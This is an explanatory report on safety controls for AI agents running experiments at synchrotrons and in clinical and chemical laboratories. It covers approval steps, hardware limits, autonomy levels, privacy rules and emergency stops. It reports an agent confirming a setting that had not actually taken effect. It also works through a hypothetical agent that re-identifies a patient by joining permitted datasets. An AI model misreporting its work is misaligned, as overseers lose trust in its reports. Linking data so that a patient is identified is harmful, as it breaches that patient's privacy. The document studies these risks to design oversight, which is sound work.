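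*Lightfall* (2026) describes control software with a built-in agent at a beamline of the Advanced Light Source (ALS), a synchrotron in California. In May 2026, a scientist typed a one-sentence request for an autonomous scan, and the agent ran the scan on the real hardware. The developers kept the agent and its tools outside the systems that protect people and equipment, which block unsafe commands whether they come from a language model, a person or another program. The developers describe the controls in their own software as a way to reduce mistakes and keep a record, and "not a primary safety mechanism".

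But an interlock of this kind monitors doors and shutters, not chemical hazards. It cannot detect that a sample is about to give off a toxic gas, which could injure the next person to enter the hutch.

### The review of each experiment

Facilities therefore review every experiment before it starts. According to *APS Experiment Safety Reviews*, visitors to the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron near Chicago, complete a form listing their materials, equipment, processes and hazards. The form generates a plan that lists the controls they need. At SER-CAT, a group that runs beamlines there, beamline staff review the form first, and the facility's safety office must then approve it before work can begin, according to SER-CAT's *Experimental Safety Approval Form (ESAF)*.

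The Advanced Photon Source's *ESAF Instructions* tell visitors to submit the form at least three weeks before an experiment, and warn that it will be rejected automatically if fewer than 15 days remain. An archived page from 2017, *APS Experiment Safety Review System*, allows only seven days for an ordinary review, and more for radioactive samples, biohazards, human tissue or equipment new to the site.

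The Australian Synchrotron publishes its classes of sample on a page for visitors called *Safety*:

| Class | Examples | What the facility requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Hydrofluoric acid | No use on site under any circumstances, and no reactions that produce it |
| Restricted | Beryllium, cadmium, lead, acrylonitrile, benzene | A risk assessment with the form |
| Radioactive | Any radioactive material | Details of the type, activity, form, use and clean-up |
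| Flagged | Materials with specific hazard statements | A safety data sheet with the form |

Visitors must also explain how they will work safely around high or low temperatures, and give evidence that the experiment will not produce a prohibited or restricted chemical.

These reviews suit an experiment that people plan in advance and then carry out. The Advanced Photon Source's *The Experimental Safety Approval Form (ESAF)* explains that the hazard control plan goes on the door of the experimental station. A person can read it there, but posting the plan does not restrain an agent, so somebody has to enter the same limits in the control system.

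### Agents at work

An agent could do the most widespread damage in the accelerator, because every beamline depends on it. At the ALS, any interruption of the beam halts more than 40 beamlines for at least 30 minutes, and sometimes for several hours. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that worked on this accelerator. The agent turns a typed request into a plan, finds the right channels among more than 230,000 in the control system, and writes and runs the necessary scripts.

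In the main demonstration, a user wanted to know whether moving the ring's insertion devices changed the size of the electron beam. These devices are rows of magnets that produce X-rays, and operators tune them by changing the gap between the rows. The agent looked up the widest and narrowest gaps of the past three days, then moved each device between them and back in 30 steps, measuring the beam five times at each step. The beam size was about the same in both directions. The measurements took about an hour and the preparation a few minutes. The team estimated that writing the scripts by hand for this one task would have taken several hours, but did not run a timed comparison.

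The agent could read data freely, but an operator had to approve every command that changed the machine. Each device also moved only within the range it had already covered that week.

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Advanced Photon Source uses agents on its accelerator mainly to read and analyse data. One agent investigated a 60 Hz wobble in the electron beam and found a magnet power supply with a much stronger 60 Hz signal than its peers. Engineers now plan to inspect that supply. Where agents can change settings, the software checks each command against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each channel. In practice, agents change settings only in narrow procedures, such as a beam measurement in the injector that feeds the ring.

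Du and colleagues advise facilities to treat an agent as "a fallible operator" and to enforce limits in the equipment or the control system rather than in the agent's instructions. For example, one of their beamline tools blocks changes to device settings during a scan, because the control server can run only one such operation at a time. But the tool cannot detect a person moving a motor by another route, and it does not request human approval. Its developers leave approval to the software that runs the agent, so if that software has no approval step, the agent can move hardware without human approval.

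*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were given more freedom. A team of agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ran a beamline at the National Synchrotron Light Source II in New York for more than 50 hours over three sessions. They mainly studied films of tiny cadmium-based rods, to map how the rods pack together. In each cycle, a statistical model chose the next spot to measure, the system moved the sample and took an X-ray image, and analysis software passed the result back to the model. The agents set up and adjusted these programs, while one scientist set the objectives.

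Setup took 100 to 133 minutes per session, compared with about six hours previously for a basic autonomous experiment at the same beamline. When the scientist asked for a change, such as a new search region, the median time to the first measurement with that change was 22 minutes.

The main protection against unsafe movement was the ordinary motor limits. The scientist could also cut the agents off immediately by closing the program that connected them to the beamline. The agent that operated the equipment was very cautious and asked permission even to alter a sample's name slightly, but another model, or the same one after an update, might not behave this way.

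One error is especially relevant to safety. The scientist had set a minimum step of 0.01 mm between measurements, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on the map that the points were still on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent found and fixed the fault in the code. The fault did no harm in a mapping experiment, but a similar fault in a temperature limit could be dangerous. The agents also caught human mistakes, including a value that was wrong by a factor of ten.

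These results come from one scientist at one beamline. Fifty hours is also too short to measure how often rare accidents happen. Even if no accidents occurred in that time, the rate could still be as high as one every 17 hours, at 95% confidence.

### The BASE scale

In January 2026, James Le Houx of the ISIS neutron source in England proposed a scale of autonomy for large facilities in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (BASE). He argues that existing scales assume a laboratory that owns its instrument and can spend a long time training an agent on it. Visitors to a shared facility may have only 48 to 96 hours, so their agent has to work on arrival.

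| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Nothing without a person | Align, measure and manage the data |
| 1, scripted | Follows a fixed sequence, even if the sample has failed | Write the sequence |
| 2, reflexive | Adjusts itself to a simple reading, for example to focus the beam | Choose what to measure |
| 3, heuristic | Searches for features that the user has defined, with the help of a simulation | Set the limits and take over outside them |
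| 4, supervisory | Plans a campaign across many samples | Veto major changes and keep final authority |
| 5, autonomous | Forms hypotheses, tests them and revises its own model | Nothing during the campaign |

Le Houx puts most current systems at Level 2. Level 3 is hard to reach because raw X-ray data often mean little until a computer has reconstructed them, which takes time. He requires the whole loop, from reading the detector to moving the equipment, to take no longer than *t*/κ, where *t* is the time in which the sample changes noticeably and κ is a safety factor, usually at least 10. A crack that grows by 1 micrometre per second crosses 100 nanometres in 100 milliseconds, so with κ at 10 the system has 10 milliseconds to respond. Sending one 100-megabyte image over a standard 10-gigabit link takes about 80 milliseconds, so the system would have to use smaller images or go back to passive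 recording.

No one could approve each measurement at that speed. Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop*, describe the same problem at LCLS-II, an X-ray laser in California that collects data faster than people can decide what to do next. People therefore have to set the limits for fast experiments beforehand.

Le Houx wants an agent to pass tests on a simulated beamline before the visit, and only then to control real equipment. A Level 4 agent would also need a safety case, a documented argument that it is safe to use. In the three sessions in New York, however, the agents made 445 edits to the programs that ran the experiment. A certificate issued before the visit would not have covered the new code, so it would make more sense to certify the limits around the code.

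### Cost of failure or danger to people

Le Houx calls Level 5 "an unacceptable operational risk" for national facilities with many users, because failures at an experimental station are expensive and visitors' experiments vary too much. He accepts Level 5 as a goal for laboratories that own their equipment.

He describes three kinds of failure, none of them an injury: collisions, damaged sample equipment and loss of the electron beam, which can damage the insertion devices. *APEXA* (2026), which describes an agent system for analysing X-ray data, likewise grades the consequences of a wrong action as none, wasted computing, lost beam time or damaged equipment, with no grade for harm to a person. These losses still matter. At the ALS, a 30-minute interruption across 40 working beamlines would waste 20 hours of experiment time.

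Radiation adds little to the case against Level 5, because the door interlocks work the same way whether a person or an agent runs the experiment. An archived 2008 page from the DOE Office of Science describes the hazards of accelerators as "magnitudes below" those of nuclear reactors, though it still calls for careful safety planning.

So the argument is mainly about cost, which a facility can weigh against the benefit. It might accept the risk of a broken detector if it has a spare, or allow full autonomy on a sturdy instrument but not on a delicate one. *A modular framework for collaborative human-AI, multi-modal and multi-beamline synchrotron experiments* (2025) includes a fully autonomous mode for well-understood systems, which seems more sensible than a ban at every shared facility. Le Houx also wants facilities to install hardware limits that block unsafe movements whatever the software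 commands. If those limits worked perfectly, a Level 5 agent could do no more damage by moving equipment than a Level 4 agent. The human veto at Level 4 is still useful for hazards the limits don't cover and for stopping an agent that wastes beam time.

Le Houx's proposal for liability also concerns equipment. After an accident, the facility would calculate −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability its simulator had assigned to the outcome, so less likely outcomes score higher. If the threshold were 5, a collision that the simulator had rated at 20% would score 1.6, and the user would pay for ignoring the warning. A collision rated at 1 in 10,000 would score 9.2, and the facility would pay because its simulator was misleading. But Le Houx also says that the facility is liable whenever its hardware fails to block an unsafe command, which would make it pay for both collisions. Neither rule would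 be enough to settle who was responsible for a worker's injury.

The variety of visitors' experiments is the stronger reason for caution, because an agent is most likely to endanger people through the samples it handles. An agent that looks for surprising results has a reason to try untried temperatures and pressures, and the door interlocks would not stop it. Full autonomy might be acceptable for mapping an inert film at room temperature but not for heating a reactive powder at the same beamline. Facilities should therefore set the level of autonomy according to the sample and the conditions as well as the instrument.

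### A request for a higher temperature

Suppose a group brings dry battery electrodes to a synchrotron to see how their structure changes with heat. The electrodes contain PVDF, a fluorinated plastic that binds the particles together. The facility has approved heating to 200 °C in nitrogen, but the furnace can reach 600 °C. At 200 °C the structure is still changing, so the agent requests 250 °C.

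The door is closed and the X-rays are no stronger than before, so nothing triggers the interlocks. The only physical obstacle is a 200 °C cap on the furnace, if somebody has set one. The agent should not be able to change that cap, and the visiting scientist should not change it alone.

Three parties should agree to the new temperature. The lead scientist decides whether the extra data are worth collecting and asks to amend the form. The beamline staff check that the furnace and sample holder can withstand the heat. The safety staff check what the sample might give off and whether the ventilation can handle it. The Department of Energy would not normally be involved, because a hotter sample does not change the hazards of the accelerator.

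Facilities differ in how they word their rules on changes to experiments. Jefferson Lab's *Accelerator Science Experiment Safety Assessment Document (ESAD) Instructions* require the same rigour for changed operating parameters as for a new form. But the form itself, *Accelerator Science Experiment Safety Assessment Document (ESAD)* (2019), tells scientists that most changes are easy to accommodate. The Advanced Light Source's *Using the ESAF Application* lets a group add people after approval, but not new materials or equipment. Someone who read only that sentence might think a higher temperature needed no approval, because it involves no new materials or equipment.

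But heat can create a new material. At 450 °C, the PVDF would break down and release hydrogen fluoride, which forms hydrofluoric acid in water. The Australian Synchrotron prohibits experiments that produce this acid, so nobody at the beamline there could agree if the agent requested that temperature.

Even the modest request could take hours to review, and perhaps longer at night, while the agent could act on it in minutes. In the meantime, the agent can keep measuring at or below 200 °C. The group would do better to request a wider range before the visit, perhaps up to 300 °C, if the safety staff are satisfied that the sample is stable up to that temperature. Approving a range of work in advance has a precedent, since SER-CAT already accepts forms that cover a whole run of experiments. The beamline staff would then set the furnace cap at 300 °C and test it without the sample, because the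 fault in New York showed that a setting can be confirmed without taking effect.

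## Clinical data and samples from patients

If a furnace at a beamline gets too hot, the staff can switch it off, and an agent that wants a higher temperature can wait for an answer. Patient data are different. Once a diagnosis has reached someone who should not have it, shutting down the laboratory does not bring it back. The main harms are:

- Disclosure: someone with no right to a patient's information receives it. This does not take a break-in. An agent that sends a patient's record to a language model run by another company has already passed it on.
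- Re-identification: someone works out whose data they are looking at, although the names are gone.
- A wrong decision about a patient: a doctor gives, changes or withholds treatment because of a wrong result.

A safety stop can prevent further wrong results, but it cannot undo treatment already based on one. These harms are also less obvious than a burst vessel, and a disclosure of patient data may go unnoticed for years. Most of the useful controls therefore have to act before data are transferred or results are released.

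### Levels of ethics review

The main US regulation on research with people is the Common Rule, which applies to research that federal agencies conduct or fund. The text in force is in the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). A study involves a "human subject" if a researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information or samples that readily reveal who a living person is, even if no researcher ever meets that person.

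The amount of review depends mostly on the risk to that person:

| Level | Typical research | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Stored records or samples, if the researcher records the data without identifiers and will not contact or re-identify anyone | Usually no board member, although some exemptions need a limited review of privacy or consent |
| Expedited | Work of minimal risk that is on a government list, and minor changes to approved studies | The chair or experienced members, who can approve a study but not reject it |
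| Full board | Other research | A majority vote at a meeting that includes a non-scientist, usually with a new review at least once a year |

Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people face in daily life or in a routine medical examination. The government list dates from 1998, according to HHS's index of the rules, *45 CFR 46*.

This scheme suits a fixed protocol better than a campaign that software keeps revising, because researchers must have the board's approval before they change an approved study, except to remove an immediate hazard to a participant. As with chemical recipes, a board could approve a range of procedures in advance and let the agent work freely within it. A bigger gap is that yearly review normally ends once only data analysis remains, even if the data identify people, and an agent may do most of its work in that period.

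The significance of the research also counts, because a board must find the risks reasonable in relation to the benefits and to "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result". An important question can justify more risk to participants. The board is not supposed to weigh the long-range effects of applying the knowledge, so it is the wrong body to judge whether someone could misuse a finding.

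### Trials and clinical laboratories

Monitors of clinical trials used to visit each hospital and check almost every entry against the patient's records. The current international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), recommends more selective checks. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry, completed it in January 2025. The EU began to apply it that July, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it as guidance in September.

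Under E6(R3), the effort put into running a trial should be proportionate to the risks to participants and the importance of the data. The sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) first identifies the procedures and data that matter most. It then considers how likely errors are, how easy they would be to detect, and how they would affect participants or results, and chooses a mix of site visits and central statistical checks accordingly. A wrong dose, for example, warrants much closer monitoring than a misspelled street name. Few existing rules give risks to people and the importance of data equal standing in this way. E6(R3) would cover an autonomous laboratory that analyses samples for a trial.

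In the US, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) cover laboratories that test human samples to diagnose, prevent or treat disease. Tests are classified as waived, moderate complexity or high complexity. Waived tests, which include many home tests, are simple and carry little risk of a harmful error. Laboratories that run only waived tests have no routine inspections. Those that run moderate- or high-complexity tests are inspected, must meet staff qualification requirements and must regularly test samples whose values they do not know.

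The FDA separates moderate-complexity tests from high-complexity ones by scoring each from 1 to 3 on seven criteria, including the operator's training, the difficulty of the steps, troubleshooting, and the judgement needed to interpret the result. A total above 12 means high complexity. For example, a manual test might score 3 for steps, troubleshooting and interpretation and 2 for the other four criteria, for a total of 17. A machine that reduced those three scores to 1 would lower the total to 11, making the test moderately complex.

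That makes sense if a machine has made the test easier to get right. But the criteria measure what the test requires of the person running it, and an AI system that interprets results may only hide the hard judgement from that person without making it easier. The problem is limited for now because a test that a laboratory develops for itself counts as high complexity however much of it is automated.

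### The FDA's credibility framework for AI

A drug company may want to use the output of an AI model as evidence that a drug is safe, effective or well made. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance on how much proof the model itself then needs. It has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
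2. Define its context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

Model risk in step 3 combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad a wrong answer to the question would be, considering the severity and probability of the harm. Assessors rate the consequence without regard to how anyone uses the model, so a company cannot lower that rating by promising to use the model carefully.

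In one of the draft's two invented examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home instead. The model's output alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from help, so the consequence of an error is also high. Together, these make the model risk high.

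Drug B is an injection sold in vials, and an AI camera system checks how full each vial is. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from every batch, which lowers the model's influence and makes the model risk medium.

The company has to show more as the risk rises. The FDA might ask for very little about a low-risk model, but for a high-risk one it might ask for a long list of information, including the model's structure, where its training data came from, how it performed on independent test data, and how uncertain its outputs are. If a person works with the model, the evaluation should cover the two together. If the evidence falls short at step 7, the company can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, introduce controls, change the model, or abandon that use.

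The Drug B example shows that a company can reduce model risk without improving the model. An autonomous laboratory should be careful with this option, because if the agent that produced a result also chooses which samples to measure again, the second measurements are a weak check. A person or a random draw should choose the samples.

The framework does not cover drug discovery, where many autonomous biology laboratories work. It also excludes the protection of research participants and computer security, which sponsors still have to consider under other rules. A company could therefore follow all seven steps with a model trained on data it should not have had.

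It is also still a draft, and even a final version would not be binding. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* listed it in mid-2026 as awaiting finalisation, and no final version seems to have followed by late November. According to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, AI is among the topics on the FDA drug centre's latest list of planned guidance, but the list has 85 documents, many carried over from the previous one. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner and the chief AI officer have both left. Tala Fakhouri, the drug centre's contact for the draft in 2025, told her that it was unclear who now led the agency's work on AI.

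Related documents have moved faster than the draft. In January, FDA and the European Medicines Agency jointly announced ten principles for AI in drug development (FDA, 2026). ICH's M15 guideline on the use of models in drug development expressly covers AI models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), and FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists it as final from June 2026. Like the draft, M15 weighs a model's influence against the consequence of a wrong decision, so the draft's central idea will probably last whatever happens to the draft itself.

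### Privacy rules in the United States and Europe

The US health privacy rule, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds health care providers, insurers and the contractors who handle data for them. It stops applying to data once they have de-identified it. To do this, they can either remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and most of the postcode, or have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. The first method is valid only if they do not actually know that the remaining data could identify someone.

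The expert has to consider what the expected recipient could do by combining the data with other reasonably available information. A recipient with a capable agent can search and match far more than one with a spreadsheet, so a determination made a few years ago may no longer hold. The Common Rule has a similar weakness because it lets federal agencies go up to four years before reconsidering what counts as "identifiable", which is a long time in AI.

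European law is broader because it applies to personal data whatever type of organisation handles it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection and requires anyone planning high-risk processing to first assess its effect on the people concerned. The GDPR usually still applies when names are replaced with codes, although the EU's Court of Justice accepted in September 2025 that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone.

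The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, goes further, but most of its rules on research will not apply until March 2029. Researchers will then apply to a public body for a permit and analyse the data inside a secure computing environment. They will be allowed to export only results that identify nobody, and attempts to re-identify people will be unlawful.

### One assay in three settings

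Suppose a US laboratory has an automated assay (a standard test procedure) for cancer drugs. Robots divide tumour cells among the small wells of a plate, add drugs at various doses, and count the cells that survive. After each plate, an agent chooses the next drugs and doses to find the combination that kills the most cells. A federal grant pays for the work.

**A purchased cell line.** The supplier sells cells that do not readily reveal the donor, so there is no human subject and no ethics review. The chemical and biosafety rules apply as they would to any other laboratory work. Whether the assay is any good is the laboratory's own concern. One common measure for screening, which *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* recommends, is the Z′-factor:

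Z′ = 1 − 3(σ₁ + σ₂) / |μ₁ − μ₂|

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average readings of the untreated wells and of wells in which a known poison has killed the cells, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the corresponding standard deviations. If untreated wells read 100 ± 5 and poisoned wells 10 ± 2, Z′ is 1 − 21/90, or about 0.77. Screeners usually regard a Z′ above 0.5 as excellent.

A company that wants to use the results in a drug application takes on a further duty, even if the cells and robots stay the same. The FDA's March 2026 draft guidance on alternatives to animal tests covers cell-based assays. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), developers should show which decision the method supports, how closely it matches human biology, how reliable it is, and whether it is good enough for that purpose. If an AI model produced part of the evidence, the credibility framework also becomes relevant.

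**De-identified patient samples.** If a hospital sends coded leftover tumour tissue and agrees never to give the laboratory the key, the Common Rule does not treat the work as research on human subjects, provided nobody in the laboratory can readily work out who the patients are. Most institutions want their ethics office to confirm this. If the researchers can see names but record only unidentified data, the work can be exempt as long as they do not contact or re-identify anyone. The hospital has to satisfy HIPAA before it releases any data with the tissue.

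If a team hopes to sell the assay as a diagnostic device, its study may need review by an ethics board even if the samples have no names on them. Under the FDA's device rules, a person whose sample is used to test the device can still count as a research subject.

If a treating doctor asks which drugs worked best on one patient's cells, somebody has to link the sample's code to the patient, which makes the sample identifiable again. The exemption for research under broad consent (a patient's general permission for future studies) does not apply, because it excludes studies that plan to return individual results. The project needs expedited or full review, and full review is more likely if the answer could change the patient's cancer treatment.

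The laboratory also needs a CLIA certificate for high-complexity testing, with a qualified director. Before it reports a result, it has to establish how accurate and repeatable the assay is. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* recommends comparing an automated method with an accepted one on samples that span the relevant range, and having an independent party review any workflow close to patient care. If the results determine which treatment trial participants receive, E6(R3) and the FDA's rules on investigational devices can also apply.

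The wording of the report to the doctor may also come to affect how the software is regulated. In August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on generative AI, which Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises. The FDA paper, which is neither guidance nor binding, grades a device by what it does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the consequence of a wrong output. On that scale, software that lists the survival rate for each drug would rank below software that tells the doctor what to prescribe.

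In the third setting, the closed loop changes more than anything else. With the cell line, the agent could lengthen the incubation whenever that gave clearer readings. If it changed the assay while a patient was waiting, the result would come from a procedure whose accuracy nobody had established. The laboratory therefore has to keep the procedure fixed, let the agent choose only among doses already validated, and leave improvements to a separate campaign on other cells.

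### An agent that links two permitted datasets

In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, deliberately identified the hospital records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching supposedly anonymous data with a public list of voters. An agent trying to be helpful could identify a patient in much the same way without meaning to.

A laboratory's de-identified tumour data might include sex, year of birth, the first three digits of the postcode, the diagnosis and its year. Removing the 18 identifiers listed by HIPAA generally leaves all of these in the data. If half a million people live in the postcode area, spread evenly over two sexes and 80 years of birth, about 3,125 of them share any given sex and year of birth. For a cancer that strikes one person in 100,000 each year, that group would produce a new case about once in 32 years. A patient with this cancer is therefore almost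 certainly the only person in the group diagnosed with it that year.

The same team also has a register from a patients' charity, with names, home towns, years of birth and years of diagnosis. The people on it agreed to let researchers contact them about future trials, and an ethics board has approved that use. The agent has permission to read both files.

The agent is asked to explain why one tumour resists every drug. It looks for the patient's earlier treatment, joins the two files on the fields they share, and finds a single match. This links a named person to evidence that no available drug is likely to work, even though nobody stole any data and the agent opened only files it was allowed to open.

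If an agent joins records in a way that identifies a patient, the study becomes human-subjects research, because it has generated identifiable private information. If the project relied on the exemption for unidentified records, it has also broken the condition that the investigator will not re-identify anyone. The Common Rule describes an investigator as a professional or a student, so it can reasonably be read as holding the scientist responsible for what the agent did. The team should isolate the joined file and tell the ethics board, though the scientist may already have read the patient's name.

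Most of the controls described so far would have missed this. The ethics reviewers looked at each dataset separately, and each was acceptable. Access permissions were also in order. A contract that forbids re-identification gives the hospital a remedy afterwards but does not stop a database query. A filter that removes names from the agent's answers acts too late, because the match is already in the agent's working files and perhaps in the logs of the company that runs the model.

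A check on the join itself could have caught it. Before the agent receives a combined table, the data system counts how many people share each combination of fields. If any group is smaller than a set minimum, the system withholds the table and refers the request to a data steward, a person responsible for how the data are used. Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, has a comparable rule for published statistics and suppresses counts from 1 to 10. In this case the group had one member, so the system would have withheld the table.

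The check has to cover all the queries in a campaign together. An agent that requests the average for 50 patients and then for 49 of them can calculate the missing patient's value, and an agent that makes thousands of queries may do this by accident. The check also fails if the agent can search the web, because the agent could combine patient data with a source outside the data system, such as a newspaper article. The agent should therefore have no internet access while it handles patient-level data, much as researchers will work in the European secure environments. Detailed genetic data need this confinement anyway, because nearly every genome is unique.

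Researchers can fairly object that all this slows down work that harms nobody. Walch-Patterson (2020) notes in *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* that one aim of the 2018 revision of the Common Rule was to reduce the regulatory burden. The rule's exemptions exist so that low-risk studies need not wait for a board. If an agent tried 200 joins a day and a steward spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take 33 hours a day, which would end the project.

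An automatic count takes seconds, however. If 2% of those joins fell below the threshold, the steward would have four to review, which would take 40 minutes. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured how often a laboratory agent makes such matches. Work on purchased cell lines would not need the check.

The objection is stronger for rare diseases. Their patient groups are always small, so joins of their data would fail the threshold most often, yet these patients have the fewest treatments and the most to gain from linked data. Lowering the threshold for them would remove the protection where identification is easiest. It would be better to ask these patients for consent to the linkage, which is practical when there are only a few dozen, and to do the work in a closed environment. That takes longer than an exempt study, but the delay seems justified for this kind of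 data.

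## Safety stops

A safety stop brings equipment or a process to a safe state, in which it can be left without causing harm. It can prevent injury from a hot vessel or a moving robot arm because some time usually passes between the fault and the injury. Controls on patient data, by contrast, have to act before the data move.

### What keeps running

Suppose an agent runs a reaction in a heated, stirred vessel while a pump adds a reagent, and the temperature starts to climb. Four controls could come into play, and they leave different things running:

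- Pause: the software holds back the next step, but the heater stays on. Epson's *Designing a Safe Robot System* warns that the pause and program-stop commands on its robots do not switch off power to the motors.
- Revoked permission: the agent can send no new commands, but the equipment goes on obeying the old ones. The scientist at the New York beamline could cut the agents off by closing one program, but a heater already set to 200 °C would have stayed at 200 °C.
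- Interlock: a device blocks an action unless a safety condition holds. It might keep the pump off whenever the stirrer is still, but it does nothing about reagent already in the vessel.
- Safety stop: the pump and heater switch off, and the cooling and stirrer run until the mixture is cold.

An interlock can also trigger a safety stop, as when someone opens the door of a beamline hutch and the shutter closes.

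The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, divides stops into three categories. A category 0 stop removes power from the moving parts immediately. A category 1 stop slows them under control and then removes the power. RobCo's *Safety Specifications (preliminary)* gives a delay of 300 milliseconds for its modular robot. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the example of a machine whose hydraulic oil must keep circulating, and notes that an emergency stop cannot be category 2. It can be category 0 or 1, whichever is safer for the machine. For example, a centrifuge rotor may coast for minutes after a power cut, so it is better to brake it before removing the power.

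An emergency stop can create a new hazard even when it works correctly. Agilent's *Emergency stops* covers a robot that moves laboratory plates. The red button disables the robot's motors, but users must stay clear until it has stopped moving, and the recovery procedure begins with dealing with any plates it has dropped. If a dropped plate held an infectious sample, stopping the robot because of a mechanical fault would have caused an infectious spill.

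### When cutting the power also cuts the cooling

The stop categories deal with moving parts, not chemical reactions. An exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, might run in ethanol at 60 °C in a vessel cooled by water pumped through a jacket around it. If the water pump, stirrer and reagent pump share one electrical supply, an emergency stop that cuts the supply stops the flow of reagent, which helps, but also stops the cooling and stirring. The reagent already in the vessel keeps reacting, and does so faster as the mixture warms. As a rule of thumb, the rate doubles with every 10 °C rise.

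If no heat escapes, the highest temperature the mixture can reach is:

*T*max = *T* + *a*Δ*T*

Here *T* is the temperature at the moment of the stop, Δ*T* is the rise that the full charge of reagent would cause, and *a* is the share of that charge that is in the vessel but has not yet reacted. If Δ*T* is 120 °C and a quarter of the reagent is unreacted, the formula gives 90 °C. Ethanol boils at 78 °C, so the mixture would boil and build up pressure in a sealed vessel. With a tenth unreacted, the mixture would reach only 72 °C, and the power cut would do no harm. If the agent had added all the reagent at once, the formula would give 180 °C.

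The laboratory could power the cooling and the stirrer from a separate supply that the stop does not cut. It could also limit how much unreacted reagent may build up. In this example the mixture would just reach its boiling point with 15% unreacted, so a limit of 10% leaves some margin. Using both measures is best, but the limit is more robust because it also works when the whole building loses power.

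The same vessel is safe with the power off before the reagent goes in, unsafe halfway through, and safe again once the reaction has finished. So somebody has to define a safe state in advance for each stage of each process. A person who hears an alarm has no time to work out how much reagent is left, and the agent may have caused the problem.

| Process | What should stop | What should keep running | Why |
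|---|---|---|---|
| Exothermic reaction | Reagent pump and heater | Cooling and stirrer | Reagent in the vessel is still giving off heat |
| Toxic gas supply | Gas flow, through a valve that closes without power | Ventilation | Some gas may already have escaped |
| Centrifuge | Rotor, under braking | Lid lock | The rotor can injure someone until it is still |
| Infectious samples in a safety cabinet | Robot arm | Cabinet airflow | The airflow keeps droplets away from staff |

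### How reliable the stop must be

Stops can fail too. A sensor drifts or a valve jams, and nobody notices until the day the stop is needed. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function needed no more than once a year, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
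|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

Each band includes its lower figure but not its upper one. For functions needed more often, the standard limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

Suppose the vessel would overheat dangerously once every ten years without a stop, and the laboratory will tolerate this once every 2,000 years. With a stop, the vessel overheats dangerously only if the stop fails when it is needed, so the probability of failure can be at most 10 / 2,000 = 0.005, or one failure in 200 demands. This falls in level 2, which also sets requirements for how engineers design and check the system.

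A new laboratory can only guess at the figure of 0.1 dangerous events a year, but a rough guess is enough because the bands are wide. With the same tolerable rate, level 2 is right for anything from just over 0.05 to 0.5 events a year.

The tolerable rate depends on how severe the harm would be. If the worst outcome were a cracked flask behind a screen, the laboratory might accept one every ten years and need no rated stop. If an explosion could kill several people, the laboratory might accept only 0.00002 explosions a year, which would require a stop with a failure probability of 0.0002, and therefore level 3. Someone still has to choose the tolerable rate, and two careful laboratories could choose different ones.

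Autonomy can also raise the reliability required of a stop. If a chemist ran this reaction 50 times a year and an agent runs it 500 times under the same conditions, the expected number of dangerous events rises from 0.1 to 1 a year. The permitted failure probability drops to 0.0005, so the stop now has to meet level 3. That usually means duplicate sensors and valves and a lot of paperwork. A smaller vessel or a tighter limit on unreacted reagent is often cheaper, and it reduces the danger even if the stop fails.

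### Why the agent cannot be its own stop

The calculation also assumes that the stop fails independently of whatever made the vessel overheat. If the same agent doses the reagent and decides when to stop, one misread temperature can make it add too much and fail to stop. If the agent missed half of the dangerous events it caused, 0.05 events a year would go unstopped, a hundred times the tolerable rate.

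It would also be very hard to show that an agent was reliable enough. To establish with 95% confidence that a stop fails no more than once in 200 demands, an engineer needs about 600 successful tests in a row. This is tedious but possible with a fixed circuit. An agent's behaviour can change with each new model or instruction, so the engineer might have to repeat all the tests after each change.

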